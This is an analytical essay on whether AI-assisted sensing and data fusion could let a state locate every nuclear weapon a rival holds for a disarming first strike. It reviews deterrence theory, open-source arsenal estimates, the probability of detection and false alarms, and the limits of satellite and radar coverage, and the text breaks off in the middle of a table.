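# Could AI enable a splendid first strike by locating all of an adversary's nuclear weapons?

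## What a splendid first strike is and what it would have to find

A splendid first strike is a nuclear attack that destroys all of the victim's nuclear weapons before the victim can use any of them. No state has ever attempted one. For decades most strategists have thought it out of reach against a major nuclear power, largely because submarines and truck-mounted missiles are so hard to find. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question because it is good at finding faint patterns in large, noisy datasets. An attacker who knew where every weapon was would have overcome the main obstacle.

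A splendid first strike would eliminate an adversary's second-strike capability, its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, calls this capability the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explains in the same interview how it protects a weaker state. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on anything that Moscow cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation. A state far ahead in AI will face the same limit when it tries to coerce a nuclear rival if the rival's second-strike capability survives advances in the technology, but may escape that limit if it does not.

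Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence stays intact. They use AGI to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If AGI can disable a rival's arsenal, the country that builds it first could dictate terms to everyone else, and its rivals would run grave risks beforehand to keep their ability to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib add that, even if deterrence holds, a second-strike force protects only the state's own territory and survival. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States, and a country with far better AI might win proxy wars of that kind at little risk.

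### The terms and their origin

Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command, not cities. Damage limitation is a modest form of counterforce that destroys part of the enemy's arsenal to reduce the harm it can do. A splendid first strike destroys all of it. Even a 1 per cent shortfall would matter greatly. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the nuclear chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China has about 620 warheads. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave about six, enough to devastate six cities.

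The phrase "splendid first strike" comes from the Cold War, and writers on strategy commonly associate it with Herman Kahn, the American analyst who co-founded the Hudson Institute. John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a collection of extracts from Kahn's books, reproduces the reasoning behind it. Kahn argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that striking first brings an advantage in most situations short of automatic mutual annihilation, and that the attacker's first objective is to limit damage to himself. The more of the enemy's weapons he destroys, the fewer can be fired back at him, and a splendid first strike is the extreme case of this success.

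Kahn set a correspondingly hard test for an adequate American deterrent, which had to convince Soviet planners that no attack, however ingenious, could spare their own society a very high risk of large-scale destruction. Albert Wohlstetter had made a similar point in 1958 in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a classic text on first and second strikes. He complained that Western writers assumed the Soviet Union would attack only in ways that suited the West, such as massed bomber raids over the Arctic that would give plenty of warning. On this reasoning, an arsenal's value as a deterrent depends far less on its size before a war than on its survivability, meaning how likely its weapons are to remain usable after the attack the enemy would actually choose.

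### Hardening and concealment

States have two classic ways to make weapons survivable. Hardening means building a shelter strong enough to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, usually a silo (a reinforced underground shaft that holds a missile). Concealment means keeping the attacker from knowing where the weapon is. The two rarely go together, because a silo takes large-scale construction at a fixed site, which satellites can photograph, while a submarine or missile truck has little protection except concealment. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that submarines are vulnerable once an enemy detects them, and that mobile launchers are easy to destroy for anyone with accurate, current positions.

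Hardening worked well while missiles were inaccurate. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a given silo grows only with the cube root of its power, so halving a warhead's miss distance helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Pimpale cites a 2017 study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which found that modern missiles are far more accurate than those of the Cold War. A new fuze should also make the American Minuteman III missile better at destroying hardened silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*.

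Silos are still useful. Destroying one takes something close to a direct hit, and silo-based missiles have the fastest reaction time and the communications that are hardest to disrupt. Their owner may also hope to fire them before the attacking warheads land, which is called launch on warning. China appears to be moving towards this. Kristensen and Korda cite a Pentagon assessment that Chinese infrared satellites can detect an incoming long-range missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. But a government that depends on launch on warning has only minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, based on sensor readings that may be wrong. A government that wants to wait until it is sure needs weapons that can survive the attack, and as accuracy improves, those are increasingly the hidden ones.

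### What an attacker would face

The nine states with nuclear weapons have distributed them very differently, and the table covers six of these states. Most of the figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The split of Russian and Chinese missiles between silos and mobile launchers comes from two tables (*Russian nuclear forces, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*) in the Nuclear Notebook, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' regular survey of the world's arsenals.

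| State | Warheads in stockpile | Silo launchers | Mobile launchers (land) | Ballistic missile submarines | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 126 | 198 long-range | 13 | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 | 0 | 14 | 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | 343 | 132 long-range, 300 intermediate-range | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 50 fighters |
| Britain | 225 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
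| North Korea | about 60 | none listed | number unknown | 0 | none listed |

Silos are the easiest of these to find, but finding a silo does not show what is in it. China has built 320 for a single type of missile, the DF-31B. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, but did not give an exact number. Even careful outside counts of Russia's silos differ. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Current status*, a separate estimate, agrees with the Bulletin on 198 mobile launchers but counts 112 silos instead of 126, because it leaves out 40 old SS-18 missiles and places more of the newer types in silos.

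A mobile launcher is a large vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. Russia and China have hundreds between them, while the United States, Britain and France have none. Winter-Levy says Americans considered it politically unviable to drive nuclear missiles around their own roads. China has 300 launchers for the intermediate-range DF-26, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The Bulletin assumes in its table that about a third of these launchers have a nuclear mission, so an attacker would have to learn which ones do or find all 300. North Korea depends on road-mobile launchers more than any other state in the table. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) predicts that most of North Korea's force will stay on these launchers and describes them as highly survivable once they have dispersed into the field.

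Ballistic missile submarines concentrate far more destructive power in each hidden object. An American boat can carry 20 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda estimate an average of four or five warheads per missile, or 80 to 100 per boat. Two of the fourteen American boats are usually in long-term maintenance, and one or two more are undergoing shorter work. Britain keeps one submarine on patrol at any time, with about 40 warheads aboard, and has no other type of nuclear force, so its deterrent against a surprise attack depends on whether an enemy can find that vessel. China's six submarines carry 72 missiles in total and seem to keep up near-continuous patrols.

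Aircraft are the most exposed while they are at their bases. According to the Bulletin, Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 bombers in June 2025 without any nuclear weapon or exotic sensor. But bombers can leave their bases in a crisis, and an attacker relying on a week-old photograph would then have the wrong locations.

The table mostly counts launchers, but the definition of a splendid first strike covers weapons, and many warheads are stored away from launchers. Russia normally keeps its roughly 1,800 warheads for shorter-range and defensive systems in storage. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think that China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles. They estimate that perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026, but call this figure considerably uncertain. Separate storage leaves China with fewer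 missiles ready to fire at short notice, which helps an attacker who achieves complete surprise. But the attacker also needs to locate the storage sites as well as the launchers, and to know whether warheads have begun to move to the launchers.

An arsenal is much easier to count than to locate. Kristensen and colleagues work from government statements, military parades and commercial satellite images. From these they can identify bases and work out how many launchers a brigade probably has, but not where a particular launcher is at a given moment. Even the totals are uncertain. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 460 nuclear weapons by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads but has assembled perhaps 60, so an attacker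 who had destroyed 60 could not be sure that none were left. Governments have secret intelligence and presumably do better, but outsiders cannot measure by how much. One open source of data ended in February 2026, when New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged declarations about their forces, expired without a replacement.

### Routes to disarming a rival, and what AI could contribute

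Lalwani distinguishes three ways to undermine an enemy's second-strike capability. A state could locate and destroy the enemy's weapons. It could disable nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors and communication links through which a government receives warning and orders its forces to fire. Or it could build missile defences good enough to intercept whatever the enemy launched in reply. These methods can support one another, and Pimpale points out that a state with stronger defences does not need its first strike to be as thorough. Only the first method is a splendid first strike in the strict sense, and it is the only one that requires knowing where every weapon is.

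AI might supply that knowledge in two ways, which rest on different assumptions. The first is to get more out of the intelligence that states already collect. Winter-Levy describes systems that fuse noisy data from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellite radar, intercepted signals and human sources, and pick out faint signatures that human analysts would miss. This requires no new physics and little new hardware, so a state could improve its software quickly and perhaps without a rival noticing. But such systems are limited by the information in their data. A better model can infer a good deal from indirect traces, such as the routine of a missile brigade or the movements of its support vehicles, but if no sensor has picked up any trace of a weapon's present position, the model can only estimate where it probably is. Goldstein and Salib make this point about the sea, where physics limits how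 much usable engine noise gets through churning water, however good the analysis.

AI could also raise that ceiling by speeding up the research and production of new sensors. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point raises the possibility that a very advanced AI could exploit tiny temperature disturbances in the ocean or short-lived wakes. Pimpale's version depends less on unexpected scientific discoveries. He argues that disarming a major power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude. A state might then be able to afford dense constellations of radar satellites and large numbers of underwater drones.

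His evidence comes from the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent, and most of both is mental work that AI might do. If AI did all of that work for nothing, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the current total, so the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three, not ten. Pimpale answers that production costs also include a great deal of hidden mental work. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost a few thousand. The argument is plausible for such components but weaker for shipyards, launch sites and sea trials. A fleet of new sensors would also take time to build and deploy, much of it in view of the state whose weapons the sensors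 were meant to find.

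## What it takes to know where every weapon is

To know where all of a rival's nuclear weapons are, an attacker must meet five conditions. For a mobile launcher, a sensor must first detect an object that stands out from the background. An analyst or a program must then identify that object as a nuclear launcher and not, say, a fuel tanker. Third, the attacker must track the launcher so that its recorded position is still correct when a warhead arrives. Fourth, a splendid first strike requires all of this to hold for every weapon at the same moment. Finally, the attacker's list of the rival's weapons must be complete.

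Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated in a 2017 study that eight well-placed radar drones, working with satellites, could keep about 97 per cent of North Korea's roads under continuous watch. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, a 2019 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Loss objects that this calculation measures only coverage. It assumes that any launcher the radar detects is also identified, and so leaves out the work of telling launchers from everything else on the roads. The remaining 3 per cent also matters, because a launcher crew that knew which roads were out of view would have good reason to use them.

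### Finding all of them

Suppose for now that the list is complete, and that an attacker facing 100 launchers has a 99 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker misses one launcher on average, and has a 26 per cent chance of missing two or more. For a 95 per cent chance of locating all 100, the attacker needs about a 99.95 per cent chance of locating each one, or about one miss in 2,000.

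Locating a launcher even 99 per cent of the time is hard, because it takes several steps and each can fail. If detection, identification and tracking each succeed 99 per cent of the time, the attacker locates a given launcher 97 per cent of the time and has a 5 per cent chance of locating all 100. That chance falls as the force grows, as the table shows for independent errors.

| Launchers to locate | Chance of having all, at 99% each | Chance of having all, at 99.9% each | Needed for each, for a 95% chance of all |
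|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.95% |
| 198 (Russia's long-range mobile launchers) | 14% | 82% | 99.97% |
| 432 (China's long- and intermediate-range mobile launchers) | 1% | 65% | 99.99% |

Some of those who take the threat most seriously accept that some weapons would survive a strike. Pimpale concedes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that even a well-executed attack will probably miss a few submarines, mobile launchers or missiles, and relies on missile defence to deal with them. The attacker would then need a second system to work the first time.

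The least realistic assumption in the multiplication above is that errors are independent. If one AI system analyses all the images from one set of satellites, it will tend to find or miss many launchers together. In the extreme case the errors are fully shared, and the system locates either all 100 launchers or none. If the chance of locating each launcher is still 99 per cent, the average number missed is still one, but the chance of complete success rises from 37 to 99 per cent. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the attacker strikes 100 wrong places and faces an intact arsenal.

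Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a failure that hides every launcher, and that otherwise the system locates each one independently with a probability of 99.5 per cent. The attacker then has a 60 per cent chance of locating all 100. Shared errors therefore improve the odds of finding every launcher, but they also increase the risk of missing them all, which should worry an attacker who focuses on the worst case. They also make it harder to establish that the system locates each launcher 99 per cent of the time, because a hundred correct locations on one afternoon then count as little more than one successful trial, rather than a hundred.

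Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe a US Air Force experiment that produced a common-mode error, a single mistake that affects many judgements at once. In the experiment, which became public in 2021, a target-recognition program was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent, so its confidence gave no warning of the error. The cause was distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the 25 per cent figure is no guide to how a current system would perform. But a change of viewing angle, season or camouflage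 can still affect every image in a batch.

### False alarms

A system can also report a target where there is none. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) explains the trade-off for sonar, and it applies to any detector. More sensitive software misses fewer real targets but produces more false alarms. A wide search can involve thousands or millions of decisions every hour about whether a signal is a target. Real targets are rare, so almost all of those signals are background, and even a tiny error rate produces a great many false reports.

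A classifier is a program that sorts objects into types. If one correctly flags 99 of 100 launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of a million trucks, the attacker receives 99 correct reports and 1,000 false ones. The program classifies 99.9 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but a vehicle it flags has only a 9 per cent chance of being a launcher.

Fetter and Sankaran give a more pessimistic figure, in which an error rate of just 0.01 per cent could generate about 100 false targets for every true one. This implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, compared with 10,000 in the example above. The difference comes from how many vehicles the program has to sort through, so reliably ruling out most of the country, or most sizes of vehicle, can help an attacker as much as a better classifier.

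The rarity of launchers also makes the program harder to train. Loss explains that developers have few pictures of real launchers and many of other vehicles, so a program trained for overall accuracy may learn to report launchers rarely or never. In the example, a program that never reported one would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Developers can penalise missed launchers more heavily or add synthetic pictures of launchers to the training data, but Loss warns that the synthetic pictures may cause more false alarms, from trucks that resemble them.

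Further looks at each vehicle help enormously if their errors are independent. If the attacker adds a second sensor with the same error rates and counts a vehicle only when both sensors flag it, false alarms fall from 1,000 to one. But the attacker now misses two launchers on average, and the chance of finding all 100 drops from 37 to 13 per cent. Counting a vehicle when either sensor flags it raises that chance to 99 per cent but produces about 2,000 false alarms. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker has a 97 per cent chance of finding every launcher, with only three false alarms. This is the best argument for sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensor into one estimate of where things are. It works here even though each sensor is no better than the mediocre one in the example.

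Those gains disappear to the extent that the sensors make the same mistakes. If 100 of the 1,000 wrongly flagged trucks have the size and shape of a launcher, every further check of size and shape will flag them again. Adding satellites also won't reveal a launcher deep inside a tunnel, because no overhead image can show it.

Using physically different sensors reduces the overlap in their errors but may not remove it, as the 1991 Gulf War shows. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about eighty of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The official survey of the air war, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any. Most or all of the objects they hit appeared to have been decoys, bystanders, or vehicles such as tanker trucks. The trucks' infrared and radar signatures were both impossible to tell from a launcher's, so a second kind of sensor would have repeated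 the error of the first. Loss also cites scholars who consider 1991 a poor guide to modern conditions. The technology has changed, but a tanker truck is still about as long and as warm as a missile launcher.

An attacker also cannot point every sensor everywhere. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Air Force, noted that the wide-area radars of the time could detect moving vehicles but had little ability to tell military ones from civilian ones. Sharper sensors could tell a tank from a truck, but their narrow view and need for human attention limited them to a small area. The study was concerned with places like China, where millions of civilian vehicles could confuse a search.

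They proposed to filter in stages. Radar would first pick out everything that moved, and software would discard vehicles of the wrong dimensions. A more detailed radar would then image the rest, software would compare the images with a template, and human controllers would examine whatever remained. AI could make each stage faster and more accurate and, above all, relieve the shortage of human attention. But like the rule that both sensors must agree, a chain of filters removes false alarms efficiently and can also lose real launchers, because a launcher discarded at one stage never reaches the next. The chain also misses any launcher that stays parked, because the first stage detects only movement.

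### How a sighting ages

While the attacker checks one report, the vehicles in the other reports may be moving. A vehicle that can travel in any direction at speed *v* may, after time *t*, be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)², so doubling the time quadruples the area. At 40 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 310 square kilometres after 15 minutes, 1,260 after 30 minutes and 5,000 after an hour.

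There is less ground to search if the vehicle stays on roads. On a single road with no junctions, the same vehicle must be within a 20-kilometre stretch after a quarter of an hour and an 80-kilometre stretch after an hour, so the length to search grows only in proportion to time. A real road network falls between the single road and the circle, because each junction adds branches. A sparse mountain network is closer to the single road, while a dense network or firm open ground is closer to the circle.

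A model that has learned a crew's routine could narrow the search further by assigning most of the probability to a small part of the circle. This works only while the crew keeps to its routine, and a crisis gives the crew good reason to change it.

As the area grows, it contains more vehicles that the attacker could mistake for the launcher. If there is one similar truck for every ten square kilometres, the circle contains about 30 of them after a quarter of an hour and 500 after an hour. When a sensor next picks up a likely vehicle, the tracking software has to determine whether it is the same launcher. A wrong match creates a false track, a plausible series of sightings that does not belong to any real target. Stefanick writes that in submarine tracking, false tracks can multiply quickly and are indistinguishable from true ones.

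Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that a tracking algorithm can become unstable and lose its targets once the density of false alarms passes a certain threshold, even with unlimited computing power. The threshold differs from system to system, and an attacker with better sensors and classifiers could keep the density of false alarms below it.

Uncertainty about a mobile launcher's location continues to grow after an attacker fires. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. They estimate that covering everywhere a warned launcher could have gone would take up to a dozen warheads if the launcher had to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it could use many roads or leave them. At three dozen warheads per launcher, covering China's 132 long-range mobile launchers would take about 4,750 warheads, more than the American stockpile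 of 3,700.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concluded that the United States had enough warheads to destroy an entire force of about twenty Chinese mobile missiles if it knew where they were at the start. Li assumed that the missiles kept moving throughout a crisis and that the attack came from submarines only 14 minutes' flight away. China's force is now several times larger, and a 30-minute flight would give each launcher more than four times the area in which to hide. Li's result still shows that movement alone may not save a small force once an enemy has found it, so its protection lies mostly in keeping the enemy from learning its current location.

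### Every weapon at the same moment

An attacker needs fresh sightings of all the weapons at the same time, so a good sighting of each at some point in the past month would be of little use. Fetter and Sankaran illustrate the difficulty with hourly weather records from 2021 for four large American bases at fixed, known locations, two for submarines and two for bombers. Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they have over land for about 30 per cent of all hours on average. They could have observed all four bases at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.7 per cent.

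Synthetic aperture radar, which uses its own motion to make detailed images, works at night and through cloud. The main obstacle is the number of satellites an attacker would need to cover the ground often enough. MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated radar constellations and attacks on mobile launchers. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites at a cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat the system. The cost may not remain an obstacle. Fetter and Sankaran note that small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, and that hundreds or thousands of them could provide persistent coverage, although each surveys far less ground than the large satellites in earlier plans.

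The attacker can choose when to strike, but waiting for the right day helps only if the attacker can tell when it has located every launcher. If each day brought an independent 37 per cent chance of locating all 100, that would happen about every third day. The attacker would know if it had lost track of a launcher, but it might not know if it was following a truck by mistake, and waiting would not reveal the error. A government that feared an imminent attack might also not have three days to wait.

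### Weapons that are not on the list

Completeness is the hardest of the five claims to establish, because the attacker cannot check it by looking again at what it has already found. More images can settle whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or whether it is still where it was an hour ago. But if no sensor or informant has ever revealed a weapon, the attacker's files look the same as they would if that weapon did not exist.

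Li explains that China protected its older, fixed missiles partly by keeping their number secret. If the United States had known how many there were and where, it could have been confident of destroying them, but without a declared total it could not easily rule out an error in its count. China could not tell how accurate the American count was. Li thought that improvements in American intelligence were weakening this protection, and saw mobile missiles as a way for China to make up for the loss.

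Not knowing the total also makes the rest of the search harder. Stefanick lists reliable prior knowledge of the number of targets among the things that help a tracking system most. If the attacker knows that there are exactly 100 launchers, a picture with 103 tracks must contain at least three false ones, and a picture with 97 must be missing at least three launchers. Without that knowledge, either picture could be right.

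Statistics offers a way to estimate how many objects a search has missed. Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a pond catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many carry marks. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish. This is the capture-recapture estimate:

total = first sample × second sample ÷ overlap

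The same method can estimate the number of launchers. If one survey identifies 60 individual launchers and a later survey identifies 50, including 30 from the first, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The attacker has seen 80 different launchers and can infer that about 20 remain unseen. Even when all the method's assumptions hold, the estimate has a standard error of about eight, so the true total could easily be 90 or 110.

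The formula assumes that every launcher has the same chance of turning up in a survey. Suppose there are 120 launchers, and 20 of them never leave their tunnels. Both surveys then draw only on the other 100, so the estimate is 100. More surveys make the attacker more certain of this wrong answer, because eventually each survey finds the same 100 launchers and the formula gives a total of exactly 100, which implies that there are none left to find.

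The error can occur even if no launcher stays hidden permanently. If half of 100 launchers have a 90 per cent chance of appearing in any survey and the other half have a 10 per cent chance, each survey finds about 50. About 41 of these appear in both surveys, because the same launchers are often exposed, so the estimate is only 61. Recognition mistakes can instead make the estimate too high. If analysts in the earlier example had matched only 24 of the 30 launchers that appeared twice, the estimate would have risen to 125, and the attacker would have searched for launchers that did not exist. Matching also requires telling one launcher from another of the same model, which is harder than telling a launcher from a truck.

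Failing to find hidden weapons is evidence that there are none only if the search could have found them. Suppose an attacker believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival keeps a secret reserve. If a search with a 90 per cent chance of finding any such reserve finds nothing, the attacker can reasonably lower its estimate to about 2 per cent. But if the reserve would be in tunnels that no sensor reaches, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent, however long the search lasts. The attacker will seldom know which of these cases applies.

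An attacker could count a rival's weapons from factory records, shipments and stocks of fissile material, even if the launchers never leave their tunnels. An AI system that could read and reconcile large numbers of intercepted documents might produce a much better count than human analysts have. An informant with access to the rival's inventory could do better still, if the attacker trusted the informant. Estimates from materials alone are imprecise, as the gap between North Korea's fissile material and its assembled warheads shows.

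## Finding road-mobile missiles

A road-mobile launcher is more exposed than a submarine because it is on the earth's surface, where light and radio waves can reach it. It is also very large; the Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile system from the 1980s, weighs more than 100 tons. If better sensors and software expose any hidden weapons, road-mobile launchers will probably be among the first found.

### The case that launchers can be found

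Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known argument that the computer revolution has already undercut both hardening, by making missiles more accurate, and concealment, by greatly improving remote sensing. Their model of North Korea, which uses eight radar drones, is a favourable case for the attacker because the country is small and has weak air defences. China has about 80 times the area, so covering it at the same density would take about 640 drones, and China could shoot at them.

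In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, a study of American intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces, Long and Green (2015) point out that experts have underestimated the ability to find such forces before. In the 1950s the Air Force was already finding Soviet bomber bases that most strategists at RAND assumed the United States could not find in so vast and closed a country. A programme called Wringer questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the war, and from 1960 the Corona satellites photographed the whole country.

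Mobile missiles were harder to find. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 in 1985, and in July of that year the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to make such missiles targetable. It included a stealthy high-altitude drone that would watch the launchers continuously. The Cold War ended before the drone was ready, but Long and Green trace the RQ-170 back to it. The RQ-170 is a stealth drone that has flown undetected over Iran and Pakistan, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. They think a drone of this kind might also enter parts of China by avoiding the heaviest air defences, but that would fall far short of watching every launcher at once.

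The other part was signals intelligence. A launcher usually travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, at least one guard vehicle and a truck carrying supplies and a field kitchen, and the crews communicate with one another and with headquarters. Satellites alone could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres. An eavesdropper who could decrypt the messages might locate it much more precisely. If a crew regularly reported reaching a numbered location, and analysts had worked out which forest clearing the number meant, a single message would reveal the launcher's position.

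How well the United States could locate Soviet mobile missiles is still secret. Long and Green cite a National Security Agency history with two pages on mobile missiles entirely blacked out, and a Russian officer who refers to Western press reports that intercepts revealed the locations of the rail-mobile SS-24. From this and similar evidence, they infer that the same methods would probably have worked against the road-mobile SS-25. That is a reasonable guess about what the methods could do, but it doesn't establish how often they succeeded.

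According to the same official history, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force. Destroying 75 per cent of 100 launchers would have left 25. Even at the height of Cold War spending, then, the American goal was damage limitation. Long and Green take no position on whether a first strike would have succeeded, and their evidence is compatible with tracking that improved greatly but still fell far short of what a splendid first strike would require.

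### Narrowing the search

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks AI changes how useful such clues are. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), written for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he contrasts the "low touch" reconnaissance of the Cold War with a newer "high touch" kind. Cold War satellites passed over occasionally and agents reported rarely. Now drones, phones, security cameras, hacked computers and satellites can all register the same target repeatedly. Bracken expects any breakthrough to come from software that combines these sources and decides where to point the next sensor, rather than from one source finding a missile force by itself.

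Intelligence analysts learn a target's routine from many observations, then use it to predict where the target will be or to notice when something has changed. They call this pattern-of-life analysis. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) illustrates it with the apps that American car insurers give drivers a discount for using. The app reports where the car goes, how fast it pulls away from a red light and how many left turns it makes. The insurer learns the driver's habits from this data, and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

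The comparison shows what the method can do with good data, but the insurer has advantages that an intelligence service lacks. The driver has agreed to carry a sensor that reports all the time, and the insurer can compare the driver with its other customers. A missile crew can leave its phones at the base, and an analyst who guesses where the crew has gone may never find out whether the guess was right. Hidden tracking tags would restore some of the advantage. Long and Green mention that New York police have followed thieves using tags small enough to hide in fake pill bottles, but the two do not know whether American intelligence could get a tag onto a missile launcher.

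Even without a tag, image recognition and pattern-of-life analysis can greatly narrow a search. Suppose that a launcher could reach 1,000 hiding places from its base. Software that measures roads, slopes and bridges in satellite images rules out 800 of them because a 100-ton vehicle could not get there. Years of images show fresh tracks, widened bends and parked support vehicles at some of the other 200, which suggests that launchers spend 80 per cent of their time in the field at just 40 sites. An attacker who searches those 40, or 4 per cent of the original list, has an 80 per cent chance of finding any given launcher in the field.

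To find the last 20 per cent of launchers, the attacker has to search the other 160 sites, four times as many as in the quick search. If there are 100 launchers, the quick search misses about 20. Pattern-of-life analysis is therefore excellent for damage limitation but much weaker for finding every launcher.

An attacker has the least data on how missile crews behave in a crisis, when they may abandon their routine. Bracken noted in a 2020 report that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles from their peacetime locations. Crews may well fall back on what they have practised, which would make their peacetime patterns useful to an attacker, but a careful country would reserve some sites that it had never used in an exercise.

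An attacker could avoid having to track dispersed launchers by striking before they left their garages. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites that could detect preparations for dispersal, but not follow launchers afterwards, could still create what looked like a brief opportunity to attack. That opportunity exists only against a state that keeps all its launchers in their garages until a crisis.

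### Cameras and radar in orbit

Aircraft can carry excellent radar, but they cannot fly over a rival's territory in peacetime without provoking it, and air defences threaten them in war. Most surveillance of Russia and China therefore has to come from satellites.

Ordinary cameras give the clearest pictures. The American company Planet has more than 150 small satellites that photograph the whole earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. A launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide would be about five pixels long and less than one pixel wide in these pictures, and no software could reliably tell it from a lorry. Planet's SkySat satellites have a resolution of half a metre, which gives the same launcher about 40 pixels by 6. But the 21 SkySats that Fetter and Sankaran describe could photograph a chosen place only about six times a day on average, and in the four hours between pictures a launcher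 travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could drive 160 kilometres.

More satellites would close the gaps in coverage but would not help cameras see at night or through cloud. In Fetter and Sankaran's weather records, the four American bases were almost never all observable at once, and even three were observable at once less than 10 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that satellite cameras should not seriously threaten nuclear forces, even with continuous coverage.

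Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) does not have this weakness. The satellite sends pulses to one side and records the echoes as it flies. A computer then combines the echoes as though a single antenna several kilometres long had received them, producing an image that can show details smaller than a metre.

The computer reconstructs the image as if nothing in the scene were moving. A vehicle moving towards the radar slightly raises the frequency of its echo through the Doppler effect, and the computer wrongly treats this change as a difference in position. If the satellite is 600 kilometres away and travels at 7.5 kilometres a second, a launcher approaching it at 40 kilometres an hour will appear about 900 metres from its true position and will probably be smeared.

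Moving-target radar uses the Doppler effect to find echoes whose frequency differs from that of the surrounding ground. This works well from an aircraft but is much harder from orbit, because the satellite moves hundreds of times faster than the launcher, which makes the ground itself seem to move. A radar with a 3-metre antenna and a 3-centimetre wavelength has a beam about half a degree wide. Ground at the front edge of the beam seems to approach at up to about 135 kilometres an hour, and ground at the back edge seems to recede as fast, so the echo from a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour is lost among the ground echoes.

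Slow vehicles are difficult for a satellite to detect, but engineers can narrow the radar beam with a longer antenna, or put several receivers along the satellite and compare their echoes to cancel out everything that stood still. Canada's RADARSAT-2 used new algorithms to detect passenger cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. However, the radar measures only motion towards or away from it, so a launcher that crosses the beam at a right angle may disappear whatever its speed. A launcher that stops also disappears, and the satellite has to find it again in an ordinary radar image. The satellite may pick up the wrong vehicle each time it switches between the two methods.

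### What continuous coverage would cost

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied radar satellites for tracking mobile missile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran report that the most capable design, with 21 satellites, could observe fairly fast vehicles only 40 to 67 per cent of the time, even on the most optimistic assumptions. The table lists this design with larger versions of it and two alternatives.

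| Design | Satellites | Cost | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
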